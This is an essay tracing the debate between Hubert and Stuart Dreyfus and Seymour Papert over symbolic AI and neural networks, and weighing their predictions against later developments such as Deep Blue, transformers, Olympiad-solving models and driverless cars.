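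Symbolic AI and neural networks both had early successes, and both led to exaggerated claims. Simon announced in 1958 that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and Rosenblatt called the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Minsky and Papert objected in 1969 that perceptrons could solve easy problems but that the computation would grow explosively as the problems got harder. The British mathematician James Lighthill made much the same objection to symbolic programs a few years later. Dreyfus and Dreyfus therefore rejected the explanation that symbolic AI had won because it worked and networks did not.

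The Dreyfus brothers named *Perceptrons* as the immediate cause of the decline in neural network research. Minsky and Papert's laboratory competed with the perceptron projects for support, but the brothers also described the book as a "philosophical crusade", quoting the pair's admission of a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" misconception about machines. The brothers thought the attack succeeded because most AI researchers already shared a belief, going back to Plato, that understanding a subject means having a theory of it. Researchers also assumed that thinking was separate from recognising patterns and more important. Perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs proved theorems in logic with relatively little effort.

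The quotation is good evidence of how Minsky and Papert felt about holism. The brothers had less evidence that the whole field shared a "quasi-religious" prejudice, and their own account offers a simpler explanation. With the computers of the time, symbolic programs looked close to being useful and networks did not.

They then argued that symbolic AI had failed because it could not handle common sense. Their main example was Minsky's 1973 proposal of the "frame", a data structure for a familiar situation, such as a child's birthday party. A frame contains some fixed facts and some slots that hold default assumptions until better information arrives. The brothers compared it to the work of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, who thought the mind used similar rules to anticipate what an object would be like. Husserl spent twenty-five years trying to spell out these rules, kept having to include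 more of everyday life, and finally called the project an "infinite task". The brothers thought Minsky had unknowingly started on the same task.

In "Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain," Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus returned to Hubert's suggestion that common sense may be know-how. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may simply learn how typical cases behave and how to respond to them. Researchers who tried to express this understanding as a theory of physics produced formulas too complex to plausibly be in a child's mind. The Dreyfuses suggested that there may be no theory of everyday physics to find.

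As evidence, the brothers pointed to the changed mood among AI researchers. Minsky, who had expected researchers to largely solve AI within a generation, told a reporter in 1982 that it was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever taken on. Winograd had since "lost faith" in AI and was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. The brothers concluded that the rationalist tradition had failed an empirical test. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, since about fifteen years of disappointing attempts show that a theory of common sense is hard to find, not that none exists. Elsewhere in the essay they were more careful and wrote only that the problem "just may be" insoluble.

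Networks interested the Dreyfus brothers because a network can perform a task without anyone supplying a theory of it. Geoffrey Hinton had trained one on family relationships and then examined its hidden units. A few corresponded roughly to features that people use, such as generation or nationality, but most corresponded to nothing people already had a name for. Although one can always invent a name for the patterns a unit responds to, the brothers argued that training the network on one more example would change what some units responded to, so those features could not be the basis of a theory.

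The Dreyfus brothers did not expect networks to succeed, however, and wrote that network research "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Their main doubt was about generalisation, or giving suitable answers to new inputs. Suppose a network has to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4. Doubling gives 8, while adding one, then two, then three gives 7. Neither is wrong, but people largely share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. Designers could build a network to generalise only in ways they approved of, but it would then be relying on their common sense and could not adapt to a new context. The brothers thought that to share people's sense of what is reasonable, a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, and would need human desires, emotions and something like a human body.

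In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest but failed on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source for the story, but it shows what he meant by a legitimate generalisation that nobody wanted.

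### Papert's essay

Papert retold the history as the story of Snow White. Cybernetics, the early study of control in animals and machines, had two daughters. The natural sister built models of the mind from artificial neurons, and the artificial sister built them from computer programs. When "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, arrived with a fortune, the artificial sister grew jealous and sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival and bring back her heart. They came back with a pig's heart, which stood for their proof of the limits of one-layer networks. Readers took this as proof that all neural networks were finished.

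Papert was making fun of this version of events, but he admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and wrote that he and Minsky had thought people were wasting money and effort on misguided applications. But he said they mostly wanted to know what networks were good for. He pointed out that more than half the book reported things that perceptrons could do. He blamed the reaction on a habit in AI of judging each kind of mechanism as simply good or bad.

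The mathematical results in *Perceptrons* support Papert, since they concern particular tasks. But the book also dismissed most writing on its subject as "without scientific value", and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be fruitless, so readers had some reason to take the book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

Papert used a small experiment from *Parallel Distributed Processing* to illustrate the questions he wanted researchers to ask. A network that he nicknamed Exor had learned "exclusive or", which a single-layer perceptron cannot do. Training took 2,232 cycles, each presenting one of the four pairs of inputs, so each pair appeared 558 times on average. An admirer of networks could be impressed that Exor learned the task at all, and a sceptic could point out how slowly it did so. Papert wanted a theory that would explain why it took 2,232 cycles and predict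 which tasks would take more or fewer.

Part of Papert's own explanation was what he called the cost of holism. A traditional computer keeps each item of information in its own place. A network spreads information across its connections, so learning something new may change all of them. Exor had to learn to answer "yes" to 1 and 0, and also to 0 and 1, using the same connections. Each task is easy alone. For example, a single unit can pick out 1 and 0 by checking whether x₁ − x₂ is greater than ½. Learning both together is harder. Papert reported that *Perceptrons* contained a proof that, in certain situations, combining tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor.

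Papert accepted distributed storage in principle. Radio signals share the same space and a receiver can still separate them, and damage to a hologram blurs the whole picture slightly instead of removing one part. But he thought only detailed and often mathematical study could show where such storage works and what its drawbacks are. He thought common-sense "or even philosophical" opinion would be of little use.

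Papert also doubted that better technology explained the revival. He wrote that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and that researchers could have done them "in 1970 with ease". He thought connectionism owed its appeal to the prestige of biology and supercomputers and to a wider turn towards holistic ideas. Its results came from toy problems, and no theory showed that they would hold at a realistic size, so he warned that networks "scale very badly".

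Papert was reasonable to ask for such a theory, but he had little basis for the prediction. His proofs covered perceptrons, and Exor was a single tiny experiment. He defended his caution as the rigorous approach, which is to assume that a new kind of network may have the old problems until someone shows otherwise. Much larger networks have since performed far better than he expected.

The essay's title refers to Papert's broader argument that no single mechanism would explain intelligence. Newell believed that all knowledge could take the form of rules in a special kind of program, and the connectionists believed that networks would provide a universal mechanism. Papert thought both were making the same mistake. He argued that even if one mechanism played a part in all thinking, it would not explain how falling in love differs from playing chess, just as knowing how life began does not tell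 a biologist why tigers have stripes. He expected neither side to win and hoped that researchers would study the differences between kinds of knowing.

### How their positions had changed

The two essays do not answer each other. Papert does not name Dreyfus, although he wonders at people who are "so secure" in their intuitions and loose arguments about computers and minds, much as he had complained about Dreyfus in 1968. The Dreyfus brothers quote *Perceptrons* several times. In an endnote, they report Papert's remark that Minsky went on teaching neural networks because they had interesting mathematical properties, whereas nobody could prove anything interesting about symbol systems. They do not mention *One AI or Many?*, though they may have had the opportunity, since the preface to the issue describes a meeting at Los Alamos where authors discussed early drafts, and the advisory board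 included Papert and both brothers.

Papert had already expressed doubts about networks in his 1968 memo, which described two kinds of extremist. "Dreyfusians" thought an intelligent robot was impossible, while "romantic" cyberneticists expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. He thought both groups treated intelligence as a special property of the brain instead of something that grows out of knowledge. In 1988 he still called it "romantic" to assume that a new network would escape the problems of perceptrons. The main change was that he now also criticised symbolic AI for seeking a universal mechanism.

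Dreyfus had changed his mind more noticeably. In a note to his 1972 book, he quoted *Perceptrons* with approval and called enthusiasm for perceptrons "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". His example was a 1963 newspaper report in which Rosenblatt promised a machine that would listen to conversation and type it out like a secretary, perhaps by that autumn. But in another note he wrote that a sufficiently complex network might still learn, whatever the limits of simple perceptrons, so his interest in networks in 1988 was consistent with what he had thought possible in 1972.

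Papert and the Dreyfus brothers disagreed about Rosenblatt. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described him as "much clearer" about the limits of his machines than Simon and Minsky were about theirs. There is evidence for both views, since Rosenblatt made extravagant promises in public but listed many weaknesses of perceptrons in his 1962 book. The brothers did not mention that Hubert had once used *Perceptrons* to dismiss the research whose neglect they now regretted.

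The neural networks Dreyfus welcomed in 1988 mostly ran as simulations on ordinary digital computers. Welcoming them was consistent with the narrower objection to symbolic descriptions that he had reached by 1972, but not with his 1965 claim about digital computers in general.

Papert became more sympathetic to networks a few years later. Papert (1991), in *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991*, told an audience of educators that some people saw him as "a kind of villain" because of *Perceptrons*, and that he would now explain why neural networks deserved attention. He was most interested in emergence, in which a pattern appears that nobody programmed in. Ants, for example, have no concept of a line, but they form one to food because each wanders partly at random and tends to follow the chemical trail left by ants carrying food. Papert thought learning might work similarly, through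 connections that no teacher could program into a student. He was now recommending ideas about self-organisation that he had ridiculed in 1968. But he still thought the new methods were not much more powerful than the old ones, and he predicted that fashion would swing back within five years.

By this time the two men agreed about much. Neither accepted Newell and Simon's view that manipulating symbols could account for all intelligence, and both thought connectionists expected too much from results on toy problems. Papert's warning about scaling was close to Dreyfus's criticism of the first-step fallacy, although in 1968 Papert had objected when Dreyfus drew conclusions about large programs from the failures of small ones.

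Papert and Dreyfus still disagreed about holism. Papert thought that spreading information throughout a network had drawbacks, and he wanted mathematicians to work out how serious they were for each task. Dreyfus thought networks were not holistic enough, because human understanding involves a whole living person in a whole culture, and he doubted that anyone could have a theory of that.

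## Was Dreyfus's critique borne out?

Dreyfus was largely right that symbolic AI would stall on common sense, but wrong that digital computers had nearly reached their limits. His admirers usually have the first claim in mind and his critics the second. The evidence is mixed on his further claim that intelligence needs a body and a life among other people.

### Symbolic AI and common sense

In a new introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus wrote that it now described "a bygone period of history" rather than taking a side in a live debate. He called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", a term he took from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Such a program starts with impressive results in a limited domain and attracts researchers as long as they can extend those results. It degenerates when its methods keep failing on important problems, and researchers leave once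 they have a better alternative. Dreyfus thought neural networks were that alternative.

Dreyfus wrote that symbolic AI had reached a dead end "for the time being at least", but that nobody had proved it impossible. He had been more combative in the 1970s, in a letter answering the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had reviewed his book for The New York Review of Books. He admitted in the letter that a catalogue of failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he insisted that optimists had to show how to program the human context, or do without it, before they could dismiss his claim that "computers can't be clever".

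In his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) illustrated the difficulty of capturing common sense in rules with a story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had used. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already owns. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

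Douglas Lenat thought earlier researchers had not written down enough knowledge. His ten-year project, Cyc, aimed to record what everyone takes for granted, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus objected that a program has to search its facts for the relevant ones, and the search gets longer as programmers add facts. But people find it easier to recall what is relevant as they learn more about a subject. Lenat acknowledged the slowdown and proposed adding knowledge about how to use knowledge. Dreyfus replied that this would only give the program more facts to search, and he predicted that hope of building such a system would probably be over by the end of the century.

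Dreyfus's brother Stuart had meanwhile given him an argument he had lacked in the 1970s. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever the trade gains material. With experience, players start to notice what matters in a position, and a grandmaster usually just sees the right move. If experts don't use rules, programmers who ask them for their rules will get a beginner's rules. Dreyfus compared the belief that experts still follow rules unconsciously to believing that cyclists ride on invisible training wheels.

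This is a plausible account of why programs built on experts' rules disappointed their makers, but it relies heavily on how expertise feels. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, had already pointed out that people can observe very little of what their brains do, so recognising a similarity may involve intermediate steps they don't notice. He also complained that the Dreyfus brothers' account depended on an ability to recognise similarity that they had not described.

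McCarthy agreed that the commonsense knowledge problem was unsolved but wrote that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". He had proposed a way to give programs common sense in 1958 and had always thought it would probably be difficult. Researchers did not begin to formalise non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns new facts, until the late 1970s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a related objection in their standard AI textbook, according to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no one could ever be in a position to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

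These replies are good answers to the claim that symbolic AI cannot work, but weaker answers to what Dreyfus wrote in 1992, which was a judgement about how the research was going. McCarthy did not say how many more decades of difficulty would count against his approach. The programs that did learn to answer questions like the one about Jack's kite were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without anyone listing the exceptions about marbles.

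Later assessments mostly credit Dreyfus for the forecast. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that time had proven the accuracy of "some of Dreyfus's comments", and that researchers might have acted on them much sooner if he had been less aggressive. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of the 1992 edition of his book, with a response by Dreyfus. In one of them, *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Collins (1996) accepted his arguments and predictions but found three faults in the book. Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He had won the argument about facts and rules, but he had not shown that anyone in AI changed course because of him, and McCorduck's impression was that the field's progress "owes nothing to Dreyfus".

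### Chess and mathematics on digital computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next day Dreyfus appeared on television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said "from the beginning" that computers could, in principle, play at world-champion level.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked Dennett's and Dreyfus's accounts against Dreyfus's 1965 report. Dreyfus wrote there that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess. But a table in the report lists chess among the "uncomputable games". Dennett was therefore wrong about what Dreyfus had ruled out, while Dreyfus left out how pessimistic he had been about chess in practice.

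Martin and Williams trace the pessimism to a short list of options. A program could try every line of play, but by Claude Shannon's estimate there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. Or it could use a shortcut, as a program can in the game of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one row and whoever takes the last match wins. The program writes the number of matches in each row in binary and adds the columns without carrying. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches, it gets:

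011 + 100 + 101 → 010

In Nim, a player wins by always leaving rows whose sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, total zero. With rows of three, four and five matches, the winning move is to take two from the row of three, since 001, 100 and 101 give 000. Nobody knew of a similar method for chess, so programs had to rely on heuristics to narrow the search. Dreyfus thought experts could never put what they knew into rules good enough to produce a champion program.

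Deep Blue did narrow its search, but it also used something Dreyfus had not considered, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of those games came up, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had often made and won with. It could therefore use experts' skill although no expert had explained it. Martin and Williams see this as an early relative of ChatGPT, and they conclude that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique. The comparison is loose, since looking up a known position is much easier than responding sensibly to a new sentence. But they have found a real gap in his argument. He assumed that a program could acquire human know-how only through stated rules, when it could also do so from records of what people do.

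Martin and Williams also found ChatGPT weak at deductive logic, but that finding no longer holds for newer systems. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, and reached a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

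These results count against Dreyfus's 1965 claim that problems with exact rules but too many possibilities would have to wait for a new kind of computer. Finding a proof is such a problem, and digital computers did it. They were far bigger and faster than the computers of 1965, but Papert had accused Dreyfus of failing to imagine such machines.

### Large neural networks

Dreyfus could have answered that these systems succeed because they gave up the approach he attacked. In 1992 he wrote that computers simulating neural networks do not count as physical symbol systems in Newell and Simon's sense. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* goes further and credits his 1972 book with helping to construct "the philosophical foundations of deep learning", the training of networks with many layers. It is doubtful that the book had this influence, since the research on networks drew its inspiration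 from the brain, as Dreyfus acknowledged. But the claim has some merit as a comparison of ideas, because he said that people don't pick out what is relevant by applying a list of rules, and engineers made progress when they stopped trying to write such rules.

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, shows how a program can manage without one. As it processes a word i, it gives every word j in the text a score, sᵢⱼ, for how much that word matters. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

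αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue against machine translation. If the scores for "pen" in that sentence were 2 for "box", 1 for "in" and 0 for "the", ignoring the other words, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. What the network computes next about "pen" would then depend mostly on "box". Training determines how the network calculates the scores, so no programmer has to specify that size is relevant. Papert's comparison with simultaneous equations had left open where the equations would come from, and in these networks they come from training.

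But Dreyfus's 1992 predictions about networks have held up badly. He repeated his 1988 doubts about whether networks could generalise as people do. He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. He called the method "a small step in the right direction" but saw no practical way for it to learn what was relevant. A feature may matter only in combination with others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so that fifty yes-or-no features allow about a quadrillion. He thought the brain could gather statistics on a scale "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". He also thought substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

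The arithmetic is correct, but large networks adjust a limited number of connections to serve many situations at once, instead of keeping a separate record for every combination. This often lets them give good answers to combinations that never came up in training, and Dreyfus had no argument that this was impossible.

Dreyfus also withdrew an argument he and his brother had made in 1988, that the features a neural network picks out cannot amount to a theory because further training would change them. By 1992 he thought this begged the question, since a network that had found the right theory would not need further correction. He relied instead on NETtalk, a network that learned to read printed text aloud. Researchers who trained it from different starting points found no consistent set of higher-order features. This was better evidence that skill does not require a theory, though it came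 from only one small network.

A defender of Dreyfus can still argue that language models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text. Dreyfus made a similar objection to networks that learn from examples, saying that the person choosing the examples "is furnishing the intelligence". Martin and Williams take a milder view and describe ChatGPT as one part of a partnership with the people who write the training text and the prompts. There is some truth in this, but children also learn what matters from other people, and nobody concludes that the intelligence belongs to their teachers. The Olympiad problems were also new, so the models that solved them could not have copied the solutions, though they may have learned the methods from people.

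Recent philosophers who side with Dreyfus mostly make a different argument from his. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that Dreyfus was "partially wrong on the engineering" and that transformers seem to have solved the mechanical problem of finding what is relevant, but objects to how they do it. Their attention weights put every kind of importance on one scale, where more attention to one word means less to another. A model can assign 60 percent probability to one interpretation and 40 percent to another, but according to Shakeri it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of probability, or ask whether it should be optimising at all. He attributes this to the absence of what Heidegger called care, which means roughly that a person's own life is at stake in what they do.

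Shakeri presents the comparison with Heidegger as an interpretation and does not claim that the mathematics and the human experience are the same. That is a reasonable way to ask what a machine is doing when it performs a task. But he also says that the lack of care explains limits on what AI systems can do, and to support this he would need to identify a task that they fail because they lack care. A program can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing. If its discussion doesn't count because it has no stake in the answer, then no performance could ever count, and the claim is no longer about what computers can do.

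*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses the philosophy to explain why language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as if they were facts. The paper attributes this to the design of transformers, which reproduce in language the relations between things but have no existence of their own in which those things matter. Hallucination is a better test than care because people can measure it. It is also where a critic is most likely to commit Papert's superhuman human fallacy, since people also misremember things and state them confidently. The argument would support Dreyfus only if it showed that the kind or rate of models' errors is better explained by their lack of a human existence than by gaps in their training.

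In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid found that hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, had come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense but had not quite done so. A digital assistant that books a flight seems to understand what the user wants, but they think it shows such abilities in an "almost imposter-type way". They admit that Dreyfus is hard to refute partly because his statements are so open-ended. Their distinction between having an ability and imitating it makes him even harder to refute, because they don't say what behaviour would tell the two apart.

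Stager and Martinez call it "disingenuous" to rely on Dreyfus's arguments to reject generative AI, because they think any validity those arguments had was limited to symbolic AI. This dismissal is too hasty, since Dreyfus also wrote at length about neural networks in 1988 and 1992, and a critic of language models can fairly use that work. However, his arguments about neural networks have held up less well than those about symbolic AI.

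### Bodies, robots and driverless cars

A television documentary that set Dreyfus against Lenat in the early 1990s presented the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as evidence that a mind can learn about the world from words alone. Madeleine was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she was nothing like a computer, because she had feelings, social skills and a body she could move, all of which might have helped her understand the books.

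Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus because they have no body, yet they answer ordinary questions about kites, water and birthday parties. Collins may have been closer to the truth. According to Schuering and Schmid's summary of his review, he thought Dreyfus paid too much attention to the physical form of computers and too little to social interaction. A language model has not lived in a society, but training on billions of sentences has exposed it to how people in one talk.

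Dreyfus did not think a program needed only a body. He wanted a machine that could learn for itself what was relevant in a new situation. His 2007 paper, "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian", criticised researchers who had tried to follow his advice. Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that played a computer game without keeping a full model of the game world. It represented things by their role in what it was doing, as a person might think of "the cup I am drinking from" instead of cup number 12. Dreyfus admired the idea but objected that Pengi had no skill and learned nothing. Rodney Brooks of MIT had built robots that moved around real rooms, but they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

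Driving is a fair test of Dreyfus's critique, and he used it himself as an example of skill. In his 1998 lecture, a novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while a proficient driver, one stage short of an expert, can feel that the car is going too fast. He also noted that the US Defense Department had funded research in the 1980s on a self-steering truck. It was one of three projects that together cost $500 million over five years, and none came close to its goal.

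Waymo's cars now drive without anyone at the wheel. The company's own studies have found that they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Papert could point to the average injury rate, since a car that injures fewer people is a better driver by the standard that matters most. Dreyfus could reply that the average is weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual scenes. If patrol cars were holding back traffic at a closed road, most human drivers would understand why at once, but a driverless car might not. Dreyfus would expect this kind of error, but he would also have to explain how the cars manage so well the rest of the time, because their crash record is strong evidence that a machine can drive safely without a human body or upbringing.

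### Papert's predictions

Papert was right that computer capacity would matter. He complained in 1968 that Dreyfus had never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do, and many tasks that Dreyfus thought hopeless became possible on much larger machines. Stager and Martinez also credit Papert's distinction between absolute limits and gaps in knowledge. They write that recognising a face looked in 1965 like something no formal procedure could do, but became routine once researchers had better mathematics and more data.

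Papert was wrong about what the extra capacity would be good for. He expected a large program to contain a great deal of knowledge that programmers had worked out, and in 1988 he warned that neural networks "scale very badly". The network in his essay had only a handful of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas Shakeri mentions a transformer with 175 billion. Some of Papert's worry still holds, because training is expensive and it is difficult to change one thing a network has learned without disturbing others. But his forecast failed because small programs are a poor guide to large ones, as he had once explained to Dreyfus.

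Papert's more general belief that intelligence grows out of knowledge, and is not a special property of the brain, has held up better. Language models needed an enormous written record of what people know, but not a close copy of the brain. However, they acquired that knowledge by a kind of self-organisation, which Papert had mocked as "romantic" in 1968.

His prediction that no single mechanism would win is the hardest to judge. Large neural networks now write prose, recognise images and find proofs, which is much closer to a universal mechanism than he expected. Yet they also use symbolic tools. In AlphaProof, a network proposed the steps of a proof and Lean, which applies explicit rules to symbols, checked them. Finding the proof was the harder job, and symbolic AI had never managed it at this level. But Lean can guarantee that a step follows from the ones before it, which a network on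 its own cannot.

Papert had also argued that a mechanism shared by all thinking would not explain how one kind of thinking differs from another, and this argument still holds despite the success of large networks. An engineer can describe exactly how training adjusts a network's connections without being able to explain why the network solves one problem and fails at another that looks easier.
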